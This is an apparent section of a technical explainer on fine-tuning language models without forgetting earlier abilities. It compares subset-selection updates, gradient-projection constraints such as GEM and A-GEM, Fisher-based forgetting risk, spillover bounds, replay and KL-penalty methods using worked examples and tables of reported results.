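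Memory use is another reason to avoid ghost scoring for some layers. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (2024) shows that ghost scoring uses less memory than separate gradients only if $2T^2$ is smaller than the number of weights in the layer, where $T$ is the number of tokens. The limit is about 1,450 tokens for a 2,048 by 2,048 matrix, but only about 90 for an 8 by 2,048 LoRA matrix.

Ghost scoring is still used for short examples. Hu and colleagues chose it for their question-answering experiments. *PRISM* (2026) uses the same products to compare all the examples in a training batch with one another, including in LoRA layers.

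### Why the overhead disappears on a larger model

Hu and colleagues compared the speed of full training steps on one A40 GPU, using ghost scoring and the same setting as before ($n = 8$, $m = 1$, $k = 4$, 512 tokens). The Layer-Wise Subset Update was about 20% slower than standard training on the smallest of three models and 2% faster on the largest.

| Model | Standard step (ms) | Layer-wise step (ms) | Added by scoring (ms) | Other added time (ms) | Saved on weight gradients (ms) |
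|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 260 | 311 (+20%) | 32 | 24 | 6 |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 493 | 533 (+8%) | 42 | 29 | 32 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1,397 | 1,375 (−2%) | 86 | 105 | 212 |

The layer-wise step computes weight gradients for four examples instead of eight, but it also has to score the examples and process a ninth, the target example. On a small model, the GPU spends much of its time starting operations rather than doing arithmetic, so halving the weight-gradient arithmetic saves little. On Llama-3.2-3B, weight gradients take up nearly a quarter of a standard step, and the saving outweighs the added work.

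However, part of that saving doesn't come from selection. Halving the number of examples should halve the time for weight gradients, but on Llama-3.2-3B the time fell by more than half, from 338 ms to 126 ms. In the second pass of the two-pass version, ordinary code took 174 ms to compute weight gradients for four examples. The 48 ms difference seems to come from a more efficient GPU program that Hu and colleagues wrote for the one-pass method. Without that program, the layer-wise step would have been about 2% slower than the standard one.

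A developer could also save time by training on four random examples per step. The second pass of the two-pass version does the same work as that step, and its parts add up to 849 ms on Llama-3.2-3B. By that comparison, choosing the examples makes a step about 62% longer than picking them at random. This comparison matters because random subsets did about as well as the Full-Training Update.

The overhead is larger when the batch has few general examples. With two general examples of 1,024 tokens each, the layer-wise step took 47% longer than the standard step on SmolLM2-360M and 21% longer on Llama-3.2-3B, because adding the single target example makes the batch 50% larger. These tests all used artificial batches of fixed length on a single GPU, so they do not show how the method performs when a model is split across many GPUs.

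Methods that select data in a separate stage do not benefit from model size in this way. *GradAlign* (2026), which selects problems for reinforcement learning, generates responses to candidate problems and computes their gradients before each round of training. This adds about 65% to the computation of a round at any model size, because the computation for selection grows in proportion to the computation for training.

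### Gradient accumulation and LoRA

*Gradient accumulation* splits a batch that is too large for memory into smaller *micro-batches*. The trainer processes them one after another, adds up their gradients and then takes a single step. This conflicts with top-k selection, even when each layer selects separately. To select the four highest-scoring of eight examples, the trainer must first score all eight, but by then it has released the stored pairs from the first micro-batch. Top-k selection over the whole batch therefore needs a second pass.

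Thresholding works in one pass because whether an example is kept depends only on its own score. However, the average gradient can depend on how the kept examples are split into micro-batches. If one micro-batch keeps a single example with a gradient of 6 and another keeps three examples with a gradient of 2 each, the average over all four is 3, but averaging within each micro-batch and then averaging the two results gives 4. Hu and colleagues averaged within each micro-batch first in their reinforcement learning experiments. When they trained on mathematics problems, each micro-batch held two responses per GPU, so a response counted about twice as much if the other was dropped.

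The method works with LoRA unchanged. LoRA's two small matrices are linear layers with their own inputs and output gradients, so the same formulas apply with much less computation. Selection also works with optimizers that save memory by storing compressed running averages. These optimizers already compress the gradients, so a developer can reuse the compressed gradients for scoring.

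## Why general-data directions do not guarantee retention

An update made from general gradients may not preserve what the general data teach, let alone the model's other abilities. Every update so far except the Target-Only Update consists of averages of general gradients, either for the whole model or layer by layer. Yet in the two-parameter example with four general gradients, the update from the best pair of examples slightly raised the average loss on the general batch.

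### What a step does to the general loss

Let $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{tr}}$ be the average loss on the general batch and $\hat g_{\mathrm{tr}}$ its gradient. A small step along $u$ changes this loss by about

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{tr}}(\theta_t - \eta_t u) - \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{tr}}(\theta_t) \approx -\eta_t \langle \hat g_{\mathrm{tr}}, u\rangle$$

The general loss therefore falls if the inner product is positive and rises if it is negative. In the example, the average general gradient is (1, 1) and the target gradient is (−3, 1.5).

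| Update | Result | Inner product with average general gradient | General loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Training | (1, 1) | 2 | Falls by $2\eta_t$ |
| Global Subset, best pair | (−1, 0.5) | −0.5 | Rises by $0.5\eta_t$ |
| Layer-Wise Subset, best choice | (−1, 1.5) | 0.5 | Falls by $0.5\eta_t$ |
| Target-Only | (−3, 1.5) | −1.5 | Rises by $1.5\eta_t$ |

The Full-Training Update always passes this test because its inner product is the squared length of the average general gradient. The Global Subset Update fails because it lowers the loss on examples 3 and 4, whose gradients it averages, but raises the loss on examples 1 and 2 by more.

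The size of the feasible set doesn't determine how well an update protects against general loss either. The Layer-Wise Subset Update has a larger feasible set than the Global Subset Update, yet here it lowers the general loss while the Global Subset Update raises it. With other gradients, the reverse could happen. The projection rule selects the update only by its distance to the target gradient, so it doesn't control the effect on the general loss.

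The Global Subset Update does less harm than the Target-Only Update only because it is a third as long. AdamW largely cancels differences in length, so in a real run the two could do nearly equal harm.

Even a positive result is weak evidence about general data outside the batch, because part of each inner product comes from testing an update on the same examples that produced it. For the Full-Training Update, the products of examples with themselves contribute 2.25 to the total, and the products between different examples contribute −0.25. This batch therefore gives no reason to expect the step to help on unseen general examples. Larger batches reduce the problem because each example makes up a smaller share of the average.

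### Forbidding a rise in the general loss

Researchers in continual learning, which trains one model on a sequence of tasks, have long used this test as a constraint. *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) introduced GEM, which stores a few examples from each past task and requires each new update to have a nonnegative inner product with the gradient of every past task. If the new task's gradient fails, GEM uses the nearest vector that passes. A later variant, A-GEM, needs less computation because it constrains only the average loss over all stored examples, as *Efficient Continual Learning in Neural Networks with Embedding Regularization* (2019) explains.

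With the general batch in place of the stored examples, A-GEM is the same projection that Hu and colleagues use, with a different feasible set:

$$U_t = \{u : \langle u, \hat g_{\mathrm{tr}}\rangle \ge 0\}$$

This is a *half-space*, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary. It depends only on the general batch, as the framework requires. If the target gradient lies outside it, the nearest feasible update is

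$$u_t = \hat g_\star - \frac{\langle \hat g_\star, \hat g_{\mathrm{tr}}\rangle}{\|\hat g_{\mathrm{tr}}\|^2}\,\hat g_{\mathrm{tr}}$$

In the example, this adds 0.75 times (1, 1) to the target gradient and gives (−2.25, 2.25). Its inner product with the average general gradient is 0, so the general loss does not change to first order. Its squared distance from the target gradient is 1.125, compared with 4 for the best layer-wise choice.

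The average loss can stay level while the loss on single examples rises sharply. This update raises the loss on example 1 by $9\eta_t$ and offsets that by lowering the loss on examples 2 and 4. GEM would protect each task separately. If examples 1 and 2 came from one task and examples 3 and 4 from another, it would give (−1.2, 2.4), which is farther from the target gradient, at a squared distance of 4.05. Protecting all four examples separately would leave zero as the only feasible update, so the model could not learn.

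The half-space also gives almost no protection against noise in the target gradient. The differences between its members point in every direction, so it has the same exposed variance as the Target-Only Update. An error of (2, −2) in the estimated target gradient produces the same error in the chosen update. In a model with a billion parameters, a single constraint can block noise along at most one direction. A-GEM's constraint therefore limits forgetting of the general data but does little to stop a model from memorizing sixteen dialogues.

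A developer could combine the two kinds of limit by allowing only subset averages that pass the test. In the example, this would exclude only the best pair, which is at a squared distance of 5. The next best pair is at 12.5. The best layer-wise choice already passes the test.

Orthogonal gradient descent is a stricter approach. According to *Outlook Towards Deployable Continual Learning for Particle Accelerators* (2025), it makes the new task's gradient perpendicular to the gradients of earlier tasks. The old losses then do not change to first order. For example, if the target gradient were (3, 1), a step along it would help the general data, and the half-space constraint would leave it unchanged, but the orthogonal method would still reduce it to (1, −1). *Gradient Projection Memory for Continual Learning* (2021) describes a method that stores directions spanning the important part of the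 gradient space for old tasks, instead of the old examples.

### When the general gradient is near zero

The first-order test fails to distinguish between updates when the average general gradient is close to zero. Every update then has an inner product near zero, and the next term in the expansion determines the damage:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{tr}}(\theta_t - \eta_t u) - \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{tr}}(\theta_t) \approx -\eta_t \langle \hat g_{\mathrm{tr}}, u\rangle + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta_t^2\, u^\top H u$$

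The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the general loss, or how quickly its gradient changes in each direction.

The average gradient on general data is close to zero when the model already fits that data well. It is also zero on average when the model generated the responses itself, which is a common way to obtain data that resemble its existing behaviour. Suppose the model answers a question "yes" with probability 0.8 and "no" with probability 0.2. Its samples contain "yes" four times as often, but training on a "no" shifts the model's preference four times as much in the opposite direction, because "no" had a lower probability. The shifts cancel exactly on average. A penalty for departing from the starting model's outputs also has zero gradient while the outputs still agree.

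A common way to measure the danger in this situation is through the *Fisher information matrix* $F$, which is large in directions where a small change in the parameters strongly changes the model's predictions. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Preserving Foundational Capabilities in Flow-Matching VLAs through Conservative SFT*, define the forgetting risk of a gradient $g$ as

$$\mathcal{R}(g) = g^\top F g$$

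Suppose the curvature is 10 for the first parameter and 0.1 for the second. The update (−1, 0.5) then has a risk of about 10. The update (0, 3) is nearly three times as long, but its risk is only 0.9. The Target-Only Update, (−3, 1.5), has a risk of about 90.

Multiplying a gradient by a factor $\omega$ multiplies its risk by $\omega^2$, whatever the curvature. Zhang and colleagues use this to protect earlier skills in models that control robots. They scale each example's loss by $\exp(-\text{loss}/\tau)$, where $\tau$ is a constant, so the examples with the highest loss influence the model least. Their models kept earlier skills better than ordinarily fine-tuned models did, by more than 20 percentage points on average. But the $\omega^2$ formula covers only a single step. Ten steps a tenth as long in the same direction do the same damage as one full step, because they end at the same place.

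Limiting updates to general-data directions can increase this risk. When a model generated the general responses, the covariance matrix of the single-example gradients is the Fisher matrix, so the gradients vary most in the directions where movement does the most damage. With the curvatures above, a single general gradient has an expected risk of about 100, compared with 51 for a random direction of the same typical length. The gap can be much wider with many parameters and very uneven curvature. Selecting examples based on the target will change these numbers, but the selection rule does not favour low-curvature directions.

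### Constraints that hold while the model forgets

In *Why Constrained Updates Still Forget*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested half-space constraints on language models. They taught Mistral-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to label the sentiment of film reviews with special codes. They measured forgetting with questions that each model had answered exactly right before training, such as copying a value into a required format or translating a phrase into Spanish. Mistral had 23 such questions, 17 of them about format. Each run trained LoRA matrices on a compressed copy of the model for 128 AdamW steps.

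After AdamW computed each step, the researchers adjusted it so that, to first order, it would not raise the loss on a *probe*, a sample of 12 or 48 old examples. All 8,192 constrained steps met this condition within a small tolerance. Mistral still answered only about 4% of its old questions after this training, compared with 3% after unconstrained training. With rehearsal of old examples (replay), it answered 98%.

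To explain this, Ma and colleagues split the total change in the old loss into four parts. Write $\Delta_t = \theta_{t+1} - \theta_t$ for the movement at step $t$, $Q$ for the loss on the probe, and $h_t$ for the most recently computed gradient of $Q$. Then

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{old}}(\theta_T) - \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{old}}(\theta_0) = \sum_{t<T}\Big[\langle h_t, \Delta_t\rangle + \langle \nabla Q(\theta_t) - h_t, \Delta_t\rangle + \langle \nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{old}}(\theta_t) - \nabla Q(\theta_t), \Delta_t\rangle + r_t\Big]$$

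The constraint controls only the first part. The second is *staleness*, which appears when the probe's gradient has changed since the trainer last computed it. The third is *probe mismatch*, the difference between the probe and the old examples that matter. The last, $r_t$, is the effect of curvature over a finite step.

A stale gradient and finite steps can each raise the old loss, as happens when that loss is half the squared distance from the origin. At (1, 0), the gradient is (1, 0), and a step of (0, 0.2) has zero inner product with it. Eight such steps take the model to (1, 1.6) and raise the loss from 0.5 to 1.78, although each one satisfies the constraint based on the original gradient. Recomputing the gradient before each of the eight steps and moving perpendicular to it, by a fifth of its length, would still raise the loss to 0.68, because each step follows a tangent to the circle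 of equal loss and ends slightly outside it.

More generally, if the probe represents the old data perfectly and the trainer recomputes its gradient every $r$ steps, the old loss can rise by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\beta r \sum_t \|\Delta_t\|^2$, where $\beta$ bounds the curvature. The eight movements above reach this limit.

On Mistral, Ma and colleagues measured the four parts on 12 further old examples and averaged them over eight runs.

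| Training | Constrained part | Staleness | Probe mismatch | Finite steps | Total change in old loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.42 | 0.84 | −0.04 | 0.33 | 1.56 |
| Probe of 12, recomputed every 8 steps | −2.10 | 1.94 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Probe of 12, recomputed every step | −0.52 | 0 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Probe of 48, recomputed every step | −0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.34 | −0.02 |
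| Replay | −6.74 | 3.74 | 0.28 | 1.16 | −1.56 |

Using a gradient up to seven steps old cancelled most of the constraint's benefit. In one run from a related experiment, the projection removed a conflict of 0.008 with the old gradient, but the resulting movement had a conflict of 0.113 with the current gradient on the same examples. At the end of that run, the model had retained none of its 23 old answers.

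Staleness cannot be the whole explanation. With 48 probe examples and a new gradient at every step, the loss on the 12 measured examples did not rise, yet Mistral answered only 4% of the old questions. One reason is that the 12 examples were unrepresentative. The loss on a broader set of old examples rose by 0.32. Another reason is that average loss doesn't determine whether the model can reproduce an exact answer, which requires ranking the right token first at every position.

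Replay succeeded even though staleness and finite steps contributed more to the old loss than they did in unconstrained training. A half-space constraint only rules out updates that would raise the old loss, while replay keeps adding the current gradient of that loss to the update, which pushes the model back after a harmful step. This push outweighed the other contributions here, but it depends on representative old examples and short enough steps.

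A second experiment compared projecting the gradient before AdamW with projecting the movement after it. Both versions used one average constraint and recomputed it at every step.

| Mistral after training | Original old questions | Two further sets of old questions | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 5% | 4% | 92% |
| Average constraint after AdamW | 7% | 4% | 93% |
| Average constraint before AdamW | 98% | 55% | 92% |
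| Separate constraints before AdamW | 97% | 77% | 89% |
| Replay | 98% | 74% | 94% |

The constraint worked much better when applied before AdamW than after it, which is surprising because only the later projection controls how the weights actually move. This may be because projecting first keeps the conflicting component out of AdamW's running averages, which would otherwise carry it into later steps. Even so, under the average constraint, accuracy on the original questions fell to 30% after 16 steps and recovered only late in training, compared with 91% after 16 steps with replay.

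Using a separate constraint for each kind of old behaviour resembles GEM, and using a single average constraint resembles A-GEM. Results on the further sets of questions varied widely between runs, but they suggest that separate constraints protect behaviour more broadly than the average constraint and somewhat reduce performance on the new task.

These results depend heavily on the model and the task. Qwen kept 99% of its old answers without any constraint, so there was little for a constraint to protect. When Mistral instead learned to extract structured information, replay raised its share of exact answers on the original questions but lowered it from 98% to 75% on the further sets. Some of the answers lost there changed in form but not in content.

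Hu and colleagues' updates avoid some of these problems because they use fresh general gradients at every step and act before AdamW. But eight general examples per batch is a small sample, the steps still have finite length, and a subset update does not require the general loss to stay level.

### Abilities that the general data leave out

An update can pass the first-order test on the general data and still harm an ability that those data do not contain. Suppose the model can translate French, the general data contain no French, and the gradient of the translation loss is (−1, −2). In the two-parameter example, the Full-Training Update would raise this loss by $3\eta_t$, the half-space update would raise it by $2.25\eta_t$, and the Target-Only Update would leave it unchanged. The most constrained update in the range can therefore do the most damage to an ability outside the general data.

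The average general gradient contains no term for French, so the model retains its French only if the changes that help the general examples happen not to hurt it. This could explain why general instruction tuning caused some forgetting of facts in the comparisons by Harmon and colleagues.

Rare abilities have a similar problem. If 3% of the examples in a pool require following precise instructions, a random batch of eight contains at least one of them only about 22% of the time. Over a long run, the Full-Training Update still includes all of these examples, but a subset update may drop them whenever they appear if their gradients point away from the target.

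A model can preserve the main directions of its starting weights and still lose abilities it learned later. Ma and colleagues tested OPLoRA, which blocks changes along those directions, on a sequence of three tasks. It blocked almost all such changes, but accuracy at classifying news still fell from 86% just after the model learned the task to 74% at the end of the sequence, and accuracy at classifying sentiment fell from 93% to 70%. Replay kept both within two points of their earlier levels. These results come from only two runs per method.

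### Estimating pretraining gradients

To preserve abilities learned in pretraining, a developer would ideally use gradients from the pretraining data, but these are rarely available. In *Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) try to recover substitutes from the starting model. Their method, EOUPCT, places a short list of trainable vectors, called a *soft prompt*, before the model's input, and the model generates a sequence from it. The sequence contains weighted blends of tokens instead of definite tokens, so the trainer can adjust the prompt using gradients.

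Each step then proceeds as follows.

1. The trainer makes a trial step on the new task and adjusts the soft prompt to produce the sequence on which this step would change the model most. It also favours sequences whose gradients differ from those used for earlier tasks.
2. It returns to the current parameters and measures how far the model's internal representations of that sequence have drifted from the starting model's. The gradient of this drift serves as the estimated pretraining gradient.
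3. It makes both this gradient and the new task's gradient perpendicular to the stored gradients of earlier fine-tuning tasks.
4. If the two still conflict, it projects the new task's gradient onto the half-space boundary, as A-GEM does.
5. It adds the estimated pretraining gradient to the result and takes the step.

The last operation pulls the model back toward its original representations, which makes EOUPCT more than a constraint. At the first step, the current and starting models are identical, so the drift and its gradient are both zero, and the constraint cannot take effect until the model has begun to change.

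Wang and colleagues fine-tuned six models of 2 to 9 billion parameters on 15 language tasks in three orders. They measured general knowledge with nine subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice test, grouped into three categories. Across the 18 combinations of model and category, accuracy fell by an average of 8.1 points with ordinary LoRA training and 2.4 points with EOUPCT. For Gemma2-9B, EOUPCT reduced the drop in science and mathematics accuracy from 11.5 points to 0.9. Performance on the fine-tuning tasks also improved, so the method did not preserve knowledge simply by preventing learning.

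It is less clear how much of this benefit comes from the estimated pretraining gradients. When the constraint between the new task and those gradients was removed on Qwen3-4B, the MMLU score fell by 3.0 points instead of 0.7. Removing the constraint between successive fine-tuning tasks, which uses no pretraining estimate, increased the drop to 4.1 points. Removing this second constraint also caused the larger drop in the other two models compared. Some of the protection may therefore come from restricting the updates in general.

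Wang and colleagues' theory gives an upper bound on the average drift over all the pretraining data, but it makes three strong assumptions: the soft prompt can imitate any real pretraining example closely enough, the search finds the worst possible sequence, and the update keeps the drift on that sequence small. In a test of different settings, they used prompts of 4 to 32 vectors and generated sequences of 4 to 32 positions. Such short sequences seem unlikely to represent everything a model learned in pretraining. They argue that the sequence only has to represent the knowledge most vulnerable to the current task, but that is also an assumption, and MMLU tests only part of what could be lost.

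### A lower bound on spillover

The projections above assume that some direction helps the target without disturbing anything else. *Local Edits, Global Spillover* (Awasthi, Gupta and colleagues) proves that ordinary gradient descent on a few examples must sometimes change the model's outputs on other inputs. The paper defines *spillover* as half the average squared change in a model's outputs on some other population of inputs. This includes improvements, so high spillover does not necessarily mean that the model got worse.

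Their argument uses gradients of the model's outputs rather than of its loss. The gradients for the fine-tuning examples span a set of directions called the *fine-tuning tangent space*. Moving the parameters a unit distance along any of these directions also changes the outputs on the other population by some average squared amount. The smallest such amount, over all directions in the tangent space, is $\gamma^2$, and $\gamma$ is the *tangent-space overlap*. With the outputs on their ordinary scale, the theorem states that

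$$\text{spillover} \ge c\left(\frac{\gamma\,\|r_0\|}{\sigma_{\max}}\right)^2$$

where $\|r_0\|$ is the size of the initial errors on the fine-tuning examples, $\sigma_{\max}$ is the most that a unit movement can change the outputs on those examples, and $c$ is a fixed positive constant.

In a linear model, if the errors have size 3 and a unit movement of the parameters changes the outputs by at most 2, the parameters must move at least 1.5 to correct the errors. Gradient descent moves the parameters only within the tangent space. If every unit movement there changes the other outputs by an average squared amount of at least 0.1, then correcting the errors produces an average squared change of at least $0.1 \times 1.5^2 = 0.225$ in those outputs. Smaller steps don't lower this minimum, because the parameters must still move at least 1.5 to fit the examples.

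For nonlinear models, the proof requires that the parameters move so little that the output gradients hardly change. It also assumes squared loss, plain gradient descent that fits the examples completely, and far fewer examples than parameters. The bound weakens as the number of examples grows, because more examples provide more directions and $\gamma$ depends on the one that disturbs the other population least. Language models usually train with a different loss and with AdamW, and Awasthi and colleagues did not test the theory on them.

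The researchers trained a linear model and a small network with one attention layer on two artificial populations. They then fine-tuned each model on changed labels for a few examples from the first population and measured spillover on the second. With 32 fine-tuning examples, spillover in the linear model rose from 0.0026 when the two populations' inputs shared no directions to 0.1555 when they shared all of them. In the attention model, it rose from 0.0062 to 0.1493. Spillover also increased when the researchers made the second population's inputs larger and therefore farther from the fine-tuning examples, so distance did not protect that population.

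Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting weights substantially reduced the total movement, but spillover remained large when the overlap was large. A small distance from the starting weights is therefore weak evidence that the model's other behaviour has survived.

The theorem applies most directly to the Target-Only Update, which moves along the gradients of the target examples. Subset updates move along the gradients of general examples, so the relevant overlap would be between those examples and the model's other abilities. A varied general set might well overlap with more of these abilities than sixteen dialogues do. But a subset update may never fit the target examples completely, in which case the bound would require less movement. A-GEM's projection adds a multiple of the general gradient, which can take the update outside the fine-tuning tangent space. The theorem therefore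 does not rule out fine-tuning without spillover by such methods.

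## How other constraints trade retention against target gains

Most developers who want a model to keep its earlier abilities use simpler constraints than restricting updates to a feasible set. They mix older examples into the target data, penalize changes in the model's predictions, limit how fast those predictions can change, or take smaller update steps.

| Constraint | What the developer needs | What it holds in place |
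|---|---|---|
| Replay | Old data or a substitute, and a choice of how much to mix in | Performance on the kinds of text in the old data |
| KL penalty | A frozen copy of the starting model and a penalty strength | Predictions on whatever text the penalty covers |
| Proximal limit | A recent copy of the model and a limit on each change | The speed at which predictions change |
| Smaller learning rate | Tuning, and often more steps | The length of each step |

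### Replay

Replay trains on target examples and older examples together, minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_\star(\theta) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{old}}(\theta)$$

where $\lambda$ sets how much the older examples count. The update is the target gradient plus $\lambda$ times the gradient on the older examples. If the general data serve as the older examples, $\lambda = 0$ gives the Target-Only Update, and the direction approaches that of the Full-Training Update as $\lambda$ grows.

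In the two-parameter example, the target gradient is (−3, 1.5) and the average general gradient is (1, 1). Replay with $\lambda = 1$ combines them into (−2, 2.5), and a small descent step with this gradient lowers both losses. With $\lambda = 0.75$, replay gives (−2.25, 2.25), which is the same as A-GEM's projection. At each step, A-GEM in effect uses the smallest $\lambda$ that keeps the general loss from rising, while replay uses the same $\lambda$ throughout.

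A replay update contains the full error in the target gradient, so analyzing a single step gives little reason to expect replay to reduce overfitting. But *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that mixing generic web text into the target data lowered the loss on the target itself, with the total number of training steps held fixed. The benefit was equivalent to having 1.87 times as much target data for instruction following, 1.49 times as much for mathematics and 1.09 times as much for code. The gain was smallest for code, which the generic text had been filtered to exclude.

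Replay is usually used for retention, and more of it generally reduces both forgetting and the target gain. *Replay on Demand* (2026) varies the amount during training, giving more replay to the kinds of knowledge most at risk. On legal text, its method adapted the model as well as a fixed 10% share of replay did, but the old loss rose by 0.071 instead of 0.125, and performance on old tasks fell by 4.9 points instead of 6.7.

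Small shares of replay can help too, but a share measured in input tokens can understate how much replay contributes to the loss. *Forget About It* (2025) replayed mathematics examples while training a model on law. Because the law answers were short, replay that made up 1% of the input tokens accounted for about 11% of the tokens that counted toward the loss, and 10% of the input accounted for 56%. The 1% mixture did better on both subjects than two high-retention settings of a method that averages model weights. That method needs no old data but must store a second full copy of the model, whereas the replay examples took up half a megabyte.

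The protection that a given amount of replay provides depends on the training that follows. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) tested a model that had learned reasoning from repeated solutions. A small amount of replay protected the model during 60 gentle steps of instruction training. Under harsher training on answers alone, the model lost 39.6 points of its earlier performance even with replay, compared with 72.9 without it.

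Replay is practical for large models. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes fine-tuning a 120-billion-parameter Nemotron model for Welsh, British culture and terminal tasks. About 22% of the examples were replay, partly from the model's original training data and partly written by the model. Accuracy rose from 54% to 72% on a small Welsh test and from 43.6% to 52.7% on terminal tasks, and stayed near 94% on grade-school mathematics. These comparisons are with the starting model, so they do not show how much of the retention came from replay.

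Developers often lack a model's original training data, but the model can generate a substitute. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) prompted Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with only the marker that opens a text, and it generated articles, stories and code resembling its pretraining data. They then trained it on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Ordinary replay of another model's pretraining data caused more forgetting than no replay. They suggest this happened because the model had to learn the unfamiliar text as well as Verilog. Penalizing changes in the model's predictions on that same text almost eliminated the forgetting.

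Replay also requires a model with spare capacity. In another experiment, Marek and colleagues trained a model with only six million parameters on 100 billion tokens, until it could hardly store anything more. Even with a penalty meant to protect its English, the model could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model of the same size with far less pretraining learned Spanish without this loss.

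### A KL penalty is a blended target

The penalty in the Verilog experiment uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_v p_0(v)\,\log\frac{p_0(v)}{p_\theta(v)}$$

Here $p_0(v)$ is the probability that the starting model gives to token $v$ in some context, and $p_\theta(v)$ is the current model's probability for it. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal, and it grows as the current model gives less probability to tokens that were likely under the starting model.

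Suppose a developer applies this penalty to the target examples themselves. For a demonstrated token $y$, the loss is

$$-\log p_\theta(y) + \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_0 \,\|\, p_\theta)$$

Expanding the divergence leaves one term that depends only on the starting model, which training cannot change. The rest combines into a single sum:

$$-(1+\lambda)\sum_v r(v)\,\log p_\theta(v) + \text{constant}, \qquad r(v) = \alpha\,\mathbb{1}[v=y] + (1-\alpha)\,p_0(v), \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{1+\lambda}$$

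The symbol $\mathbb{1}[v=y]$ is 1 for the demonstrated token and 0 for all others. The sum is smallest when the model's probabilities equal $r$. The penalty therefore amounts to training toward a blend of the demonstrated token and the starting model's predictions, as *Balancing Capability Acquisition and Retention in Offline Agent Fine-Tuning* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) points out.

For example, suppose there are three possible next tokens, and the starting model gives the demonstrated one a probability of 0.2.

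| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Weight $\alpha$ on the demonstration | Demonstrated token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

This gives a second range from no change to full fitting, measured in the model's outputs. With $\lambda = 1$, training doesn't reward raising the demonstrated token's probability above 0.6, which limits how confidently the model can memorize. With $\lambda = 4$, the demonstrated token becomes more likely but still isn't the top choice, so a model that always picks its top choice would behave as before.

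Hu and colleagues' feasible sets limit the directions a step can take, while a blended target specifies where the predictions should end up. The penalty has no gradient until the model has moved, so the first step is exactly the Target-Only Update at any penalty strength.

The penalty's effect also depends on which text it covers. On target examples, such as chat dialogues, it keeps the model close to its old predictions but doesn't directly constrain its predictions on other tasks, such as translating French. Marek and colleagues apply it to replay text instead, so the model isn't trained toward both the demonstrated tokens and its old predictions in the same contexts. If the starting model wrote the replay text, this penalty and ordinary replay have the same gradient on average. Replay's gradient is noisier because it uses one sampled token at each position instead of the starting model's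 probabilities for all possible tokens.

### Different blends for different tokens

A single value of $\alpha$ treats every token in a demonstration as equally worth learning. Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoFT*, instead set a minimum probability $\tau$ for demonstrated tokens and change the starting model's predictions only as much as this requires. The weight on a demonstrated token is then

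$$\alpha = \frac{\max\{\tau - p_0(y),\, 0\}}{1 - p_0(y)}$$

With a minimum of 0.7, a token gets a weight of 2/3 if the starting model gave it a probability of 0.1, and a weight of zero if the model gave it 0.9. The minimum varies between examples so that each example closes the same chosen fraction of the gap between the starting model and full fitting.

Li and colleagues work with recordings of software agents, in which each turn contains reasoning followed by an action. Their method, *Privilege-Guided SFT* (PG-SFT), shows the frozen starting model the action in advance and measures how much this hint raises the probabilities of the turn's tokens. The turn's weight is the total rise divided by the rise if every token reached a probability of 1. If the hint raises one token from 0.4 to 0.7 and another from 0.8 to 0.9, the weight is (0.3 + 0.1)/(0.6 + 0.2), or 0.5. Turns whose wording follows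 from the action therefore get more weight than turns full of incidental wording.

*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) also varies the balance, by adding a KL penalty to a loss that already weights the examples unequally.

### Limiting the speed of change

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning*, borrow a limit from reinforcement learning. Their method, PSFT, compares the current model with a recent copy of itself and maximizes, averaged over the demonstrated tokens,

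$$\min\left(\frac{p_\theta(y)}{p_{\mathrm{old}}(y)},\; 1+\epsilon\right)$$

where $p_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the copy's probability. With $\epsilon = 0.28$, a token that the copy gave a probability of 0.1 stops contributing to the gradient once it reaches 0.128. When the trainer replaces the copy with a newer one, the token can rise again, to about 0.164. After nine such rounds it could exceed 0.9. The method therefore limits how fast predictions change but does not pull the model back toward its starting point. Even the speed limit is loose, since training on other tokens can push this one past 0.128.

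Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning via Explicit Distributional Control*, introduce *Anchored Learning*, which first fine-tunes a copy of the model in the ordinary way and freezes it. It then starts again from the original model and trains it in rounds. Each round's target is a blend of the current model's predictions and those of the fine-tuned copy. If the model reaches every target exactly, its predictions after $t$ rounds are

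$$p_t = (1-\alpha)^t\, p_0 + \left[1-(1-\alpha)^t\right] p_{\mathrm{SFT}}$$

With the usual settings of $\alpha = 0.5$ and five rounds, only 1/32 of the weight remains on the original predictions. The main experiments blended log-probabilities instead, with the same weights.

This theory cannot explain why the method would prevent forgetting. It implies that the final model should behave almost exactly like the ordinary fine-tuned copy on the target examples, and that copy lost nearly all its other abilities in the experiments on mathematics problems and medical calculations. Any retention must come from something the theory leaves out, such as rounds that don't reach their targets or the effect of gentler training on predictions for other text.

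### A smaller learning rate

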